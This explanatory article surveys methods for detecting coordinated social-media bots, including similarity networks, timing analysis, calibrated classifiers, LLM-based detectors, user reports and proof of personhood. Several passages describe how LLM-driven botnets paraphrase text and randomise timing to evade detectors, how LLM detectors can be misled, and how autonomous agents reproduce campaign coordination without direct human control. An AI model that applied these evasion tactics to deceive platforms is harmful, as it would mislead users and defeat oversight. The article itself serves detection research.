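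Jaccard similarity is a common measure of how strongly two accounts are connected. It is the number of items both accounts used divided by the number that at least one of them used. Two accounts that each posted 20 links, 15 of them the same, have a similarity of 15/25, or 0.6. Two unrelated accounts that each posted 20 links and happen to have two newspaper articles in common have a similarity of 2/38, or about 0.05.

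Another approach, TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare items. The weight is typically ln(*N*/*n*), where *n* is the number of accounts that used the item and *N* is the total number of accounts. Among 10,000 accounts, a link posted by 5,000 gets a weight of 0.7, and one posted by only five gets 7.6. A program then searches the network for tightly connected groups and returns them as suspects.

Detectors can also compare the timing of accounts' activity. SynchroTrap, which Cresci's team describes, groups accounts that performed the same action within the same time interval. DeBot compares whole timelines, using a measure that can match two patterns of activity even if one runs slightly behind the other.

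A program that combines several kinds of evidence works better if it keeps each kind separate. If 20 accounts coordinate only by retweeting, while thousands of ordinary users post the same popular hashtags, merging both kinds of connection into one network can hide the 20 accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities* cites evidence that a network with a separate layer for each kind of action reveals groups that a merged network misses.

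A platform with 200 million accounts has about 20 quadrillion pairs to compare, so programs have to skip most of them, for example by comparing only accounts that have a rare item in common. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* called this problem of scale one of the most pressing for group methods. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a newer system, Social-LLM, that trains on small samples of the network.

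### Fans and activists also act together

These methods assume that genuine users behave somewhat differently from one another. But people who care about the same thing often behave alike, so someone has to decide how much similarity is suspicious.

Suppose a singer has 10,000 devoted fans, each with an 80% chance of reposting an announcement within five minutes. A marketing firm also runs 1,000 bots for the singer, each with a 90% chance of doing so. The table shows the results after 20 announcements if a platform flags every account that reposted at least a set number of them within five minutes.

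| Minimum prompt reposts | Bots flagged | Fans flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 122 | 115 | 51% |
| 19 of 20 | 392 | 692 | 36% |
| 18 of 20 | 677 | 2,061 | 25% |

More observations help distinguish bots from fans. Over 200 announcements, a minimum of 171 would flag about 98% of the bots and 3% of the fans. But if the firm slowed its bots to the fans' rate, no threshold would separate them.

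In 2020, *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* reported that nobody had yet proposed a computational way to tell authentic from inauthentic coordination. Activity outside the campaign can help. Real fans presumably have different friends and interests and joined the platform at different times, but the Rome accounts had unusually similar creation dates and follower counts.

Choosing a threshold still requires hand labels. A platform can't know that 18 reposts out of 20 is too low a threshold unless someone has checked which of the flagged accounts are fans. Setting a threshold takes fewer labels than training a classifier with 1,000 features, but the labels have to come from the same kind of community, because a threshold that suits pop fans may not suit a protest movement.

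### What varied text and timing hide

Group detection methods used to find many botnets by looking for copied sentences. But two posts from one campaign might read "The new data centre will double your power bill" and "Expect to pay twice as much for electricity once that server farm opens." These posts share no words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. A language model can produce thousands of such variations.

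A program can instead compare meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. This would connect the two posts about data centres, but also connect them to posts by people who really are worried about their bills. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussions on Telegram in which the researchers know who is coordinating, is partly meant to measure how much coordination this approach can recover after paraphrase and translation.

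Independent timing weakens the other main signal, synchronized activity. If 50 accounts repost a message within five minutes, a program can easily connect them. If each account picks a random moment in the day, on average only about one in 290 acts in any given five minutes. Operators seem to be adapting in this way. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites recent studies in which coordinated accounts changed their posting intervals and adjusted their language to resemble genuine communities.

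Accounts working toward a common goal have more trouble hiding it when the goal has a specific beneficiary. Yang and Menczer suggest that group methods could find the fox8 accounts from the links and hashtags they share and their interactions with each other, but warn that this may not work on other botnets that use language models. A rare link shared by several accounts is strong evidence of coordination however the posts are worded, and an operator who wants traffic to a website can't leave the link out of every post. But a campaign to make voters cynical has no website to promote, and its accounts can each complain about something different.

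Weak signals can also be stronger evidence when combined. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes combining networks with language models to find accounts that both post in sync and use similar generated phrasing. *Behavior Change as a Signal* proposes tracking changes in an account's behaviour, which could expose bought or hijacked accounts. If 200 old, unrelated accounts all switch to the same subject in one week, that change connects them even though their new posts differ.

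Language models also make similar behaviour harder to interpret. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. Similar behaviour may therefore show only that accounts use similar software, not that one operator directs them.

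### Testing and training on simulated bots

A team can also make its own bots, so it knows their labels are correct. Cresci's team suggested in 2019 that simulated evolution could supply a stream of fresh training data, but didn't report training a detector on it. The clearest gain so far is in detectors of generated text, which improved on fox8 after their makers trained them on imitations of real users' messages.

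Other recent experiments test detectors on simulated bots. Bu and colleagues trained detectors on TwiBot-22 and tested them on four simulations, including one with 1,000 agents over 50 rounds of interaction. In their TRACE-Bot test, Wang and colleagues used one simulation for both training and testing. Neither experiment shows whether training on simulated bots would help a detector find real ones. A better test would be to train a detector on simulated bots and then see whether it finds accounts that a platform had removed after an investigation.

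### Reusing old labels

Three studies from 2026 try to make old labels last longer.

| Method | Test accounts | Gain | Were the test bots new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-invariant training (March) | TwiBot-20 and fox8 | Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.8% on TwiBot-20 and from 93.7% to 96.4% on fox8 | No. They were newer than the training bots but dated from 2020 and 2023 |
| Account-history features (June) | 2,432 Twitter accounts, by cross-validation | AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for text features | No. They dated from 2017 and 2018 |
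| Calibrated scores (September) | Mainly TwiBot-22 | Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.09, while AUC stayed at 0.78 | No. They came from an old benchmark |

The March method, by Qiao and colleagues, is a form of domain adaptation, which tries to apply what a classifier has learned from one collection of accounts to another. It first turns every account into a short text in the same format. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 summarises the account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose, and a template lists its profile details. A smaller language model then learns from these texts to classify accounts from 13 older datasets.

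Two further steps discourage the smaller model from learning shortcuts. A second program tries to guess which dataset each account came from, and training adjusts the smaller model to make that guess harder. The team also rewards the model for representing bots from different datasets similarly, and humans likewise. The quantity that training minimises is

*L* = *L*(classification) + 0.2 × *L*(dataset) + 0.2 × *L*(similarity)

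The first term measures errors on the labels, and the other two measure how far the model falls short on these extra aims.

The gains in the table compare the full method with a version that lacks both extra steps. Those steps added fewer than three points to accuracy on TwiBot-20. Training on the older labelled datasets added much more, raising the small model's accuracy from 55% without training to about 77%. The extra steps also made the results more stable, reducing the standard deviation on TwiBot-20 over five runs from 2.1 points to 0.2.

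The post summaries helped only on fox8, where they raised accuracy from 90% to 96%. On TwiBot-20, profile details alone did just as well, which makes the method vulnerable to missing profile data. When Qiao's team hid another 40% of the profile fields, accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell to 69%.

An existing adaptation method by Song and colleagues did no better in the same study. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 63.3% with one graph-based detector and fell from 69.9% to 67.7% with another, though the results varied less between runs.

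### Features that are hard to rewrite

Katyal uses features that a language model can't change, such as account age and follower counts, in the hope that labels based on them stay useful for longer. To simulate a language model, Katyal rewrote the bots' tweets to contain as many links, hashtags and mentions as human tweets. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, and to 0.466 in a harsher test that replaced the bots' text features with those of humans. The account-history classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981.

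This last result was certain in advance because no account-history feature depends on the text. The experiment shows that text features are fragile, but it doesn't test account history against an operator who tries to fake it, for example by buying old accounts. Katyal acknowledges this gap and suggests looking for sudden changes in an account's activity.

Account age, the most important feature in the combined model, also becomes less reliable as the platform gets older. On 1 January 2018, the human accounts in Katyal's data were on average 2,420 days old and the bot accounts 1,429. A bot account created in April 2020 is now as old as the average human account was then. A platform would have to retrain the classifier or measure age relative to other current accounts.

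On the held-out accounts, the account-history classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of humans and missed 11.8% of bots. If 5% of accounts were bots, about 58% of the flagged accounts would be bots. That would be a good result for automatic detection, but the estimate assumes that a platform's ordinary users resemble the human accounts in Katyal's data, nearly half of which had a verified badge.

### Scores that admit uncertainty

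A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the accounts that score 0.8 really are bots. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, combined four classifiers, which use an account's connections, profile, text and behaviour. Each classifier's score *p* passes through a correction that the team fitted on labelled accounts outside the training set:

*q* = σ(*a* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*)

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *a* and *b* are the fitted values. The final score is a weighted average of the corrected scores.

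Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of bots. An error of 0.26 is large, since it could mean that only 54% of the accounts that score 0.8 are bots. The correction cut the error to 0.09, but AUC didn't change, because the correction hardly altered the ranking of accounts. The corrected scores are therefore more accurate as probabilities but no better at separating bots from humans.

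Calibrated scores let a platform match its response to the evidence. Let *B* be the harm of leaving a bot alone and *H* the harm of taking action against a person. Acting does more good than harm on average if the probability that the account is a bot exceeds

*H* / (*H* + *B*)

If suspending a person does 19 times as much harm as leaving a bot alone, the platform should suspend only accounts whose estimated probability of being a bot is above 0.95. If asking a person to complete a quick check does a quarter as much harm as leaving a bot alone, the platform can ask every account with a probability above 0.2 to complete one.

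Qian and colleagues' system gives a yes-or-no answer at a threshold chosen to maximise F1 on labelled accounts. In one comparison on TwiBot-22, the same scores gave an F1 of 0.594 at a threshold of 0.19 and 0.436 at 0.5. A platform with a different share of bots would need a new threshold and a new correction. The scores are also calibrated to TwiBot-22's labels, most of which came from classifiers, so a score of 0.8 estimates the chance that an account is labelled a bot, which may differ from the chance that it is one.

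In another test, the team replaced bots' text with matching text by humans. The text classifier then caught 60% of these bots, down from 100%, while the combined system stayed stable. Another part of the system looks for disagreement between the four classifiers, such as humanlike text on an account with suspicious connections. On 100,000 test accounts, it corrected 102 wrong answers and made 50 correct ones wrong.

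### Language models as detectors

A language model can classify accounts without any labelled examples. The user gives it a profile and some posts and asks whether the account is a bot. It can also explain its answer, though the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

Accuracy varies widely between models. On fox8, for example, Qiao's team got 39.5% with GPT-5.4-nano and 80.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4-nano is a small model, so these results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. But a better model would still have only the information on the profile, which isn't enough to identify a well-disguised account.

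Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2024. Some studies reported more than 98% accuracy on particular benchmarks, but in others up to 29.6% of bots that used language models evaded detection. Fine-tuning on labelled accounts helped a great deal in the 2026 experiment with adaptive bots, but it brings back the need for labels. Detectors that use language models can also be misled. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, found that this cut detection accuracy by up to 48%, while combining several models kept it at about 86%.

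Cost limits how many accounts a platform can check this way. If a platform gives the model 200 posts per account, at 40 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and pays 10 cents per million tokens, checking 200 million accounts once would take 1.6 trillion tokens and cost $160,000. A random forest that uses a few profile fields costs almost nothing. It is therefore sensible to use a cheap detector to select the doubtful accounts and run a language model only on those, although the model then can't catch bots that the cheap detector missed. Qiao's team lists the computing cost of its summaries as a subject for future work, and Qian's team does the same for speed under heavy use.

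### User reports

Reports from users are another source of evidence that platforms already have. If a detector and users make independent mistakes, their evidence multiplies:

odds(bot, given both) = odds(bot) × *D* × *U*

*D* is the probability that the detector flags a bot divided by the probability that it flags a person, and *U* is the same ratio for user reports. Suppose 5% of accounts are bots, the detector flags 90% of bots and 5% of people, and users report 20% of bots and 2% of people. Then *D* is 18 and *U* is 10. The chance that an account is a bot is 49% if it is flagged, 34% if it is reported, and 90% if it is both.

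Only 18% of the bots would be both flagged and reported, so the combination is better for deciding which accounts to review first than for finding most bots. In the 2026 experiment, adding human reports to the best detector raised F1 only slightly. The formula also assumes that flags and reports are independent, which is probably too optimistic. A sincere activist who posts all day may trigger the detector and annoy opponents for the same reason, and the formula would then count the same evidence twice. Organised groups can also report someone they want to silence, so a platform should give little weight to many reports that arrive at once from accounts with the same politics.

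### Evidence that only platforms hold

Platforms can build the same kind of network from devices, IP addresses, phone numbers and login times. These links are much stronger evidence than similar posts, because 300 accounts that log in from one phone almost certainly have one controller. The method doesn't depend on language or style, and it can also expose trolls, who leave no trace of automation.

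Detection based on shared connections between accounts still needs a threshold, because legitimate accounts can share them too. Students in a hall of residence may use the same IP address, a family may share a tablet, and an agency may manage accounts for dozens of clients. Operators can also pay to keep their accounts separate, so this method works partly by raising their costs.

Outsiders can't check how well these methods work, because platforms mostly publish how many accounts they removed. That number can rise because detection improved, because bots became more common or because the platform removed more genuine users. To tell these causes apart, a platform would also have to estimate how many fake accounts remained and how many removed accounts were genuine.

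Outside researchers can partly measure how accurately a platform removes fake accounts by following accounts whose origin they know, as Cresci and colleagues did with the Rome accounts and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did with the accounts behind bought engagement. These tests show how many fake accounts the platform misses, but not how many genuine accounts it wrongly removes. To measure wrongful removals, independent reviewers would need a random sample of removed accounts and the private records behind each decision.

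### Proof of personhood

In a proof-of-personhood check, an account's owner shows that they are a real person, and ideally that they have no other accounts. The check needs no labelled bots and doesn't become less reliable when bots write better. Its main advantage is that it makes running many accounts more expensive. If a platform allowed one account per person, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would have to recruit 1,000 people. Paying them $5 each would cost $5,000, whereas 1,000 fake accounts on X cost about €13 in 2025.

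The simplest checks, such as a selfie video, show only that a person was present, and one person may be able to pass them repeatedly to verify many accounts. Stronger checks use identity documents or biometric data such as face or iris scans, which can show that each person has only one account. These checks also create records that criminals could steal or that a government could use to identify a dissident who posts under a pseudonym.

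A separate organisation can reduce this risk by checking each person once and issuing a digital token that confirms they are unique without revealing their name. The platform then never sees the passport. But the organisation still has to be trustworthy, and people can sell or lend their tokens.

Platforms can also limit the checks to accounts that already look suspicious, as X has done since October 2026. Fewer people then have to give up personal data, but the loss of privacy falls mostly on those the detector tends to misjudge.
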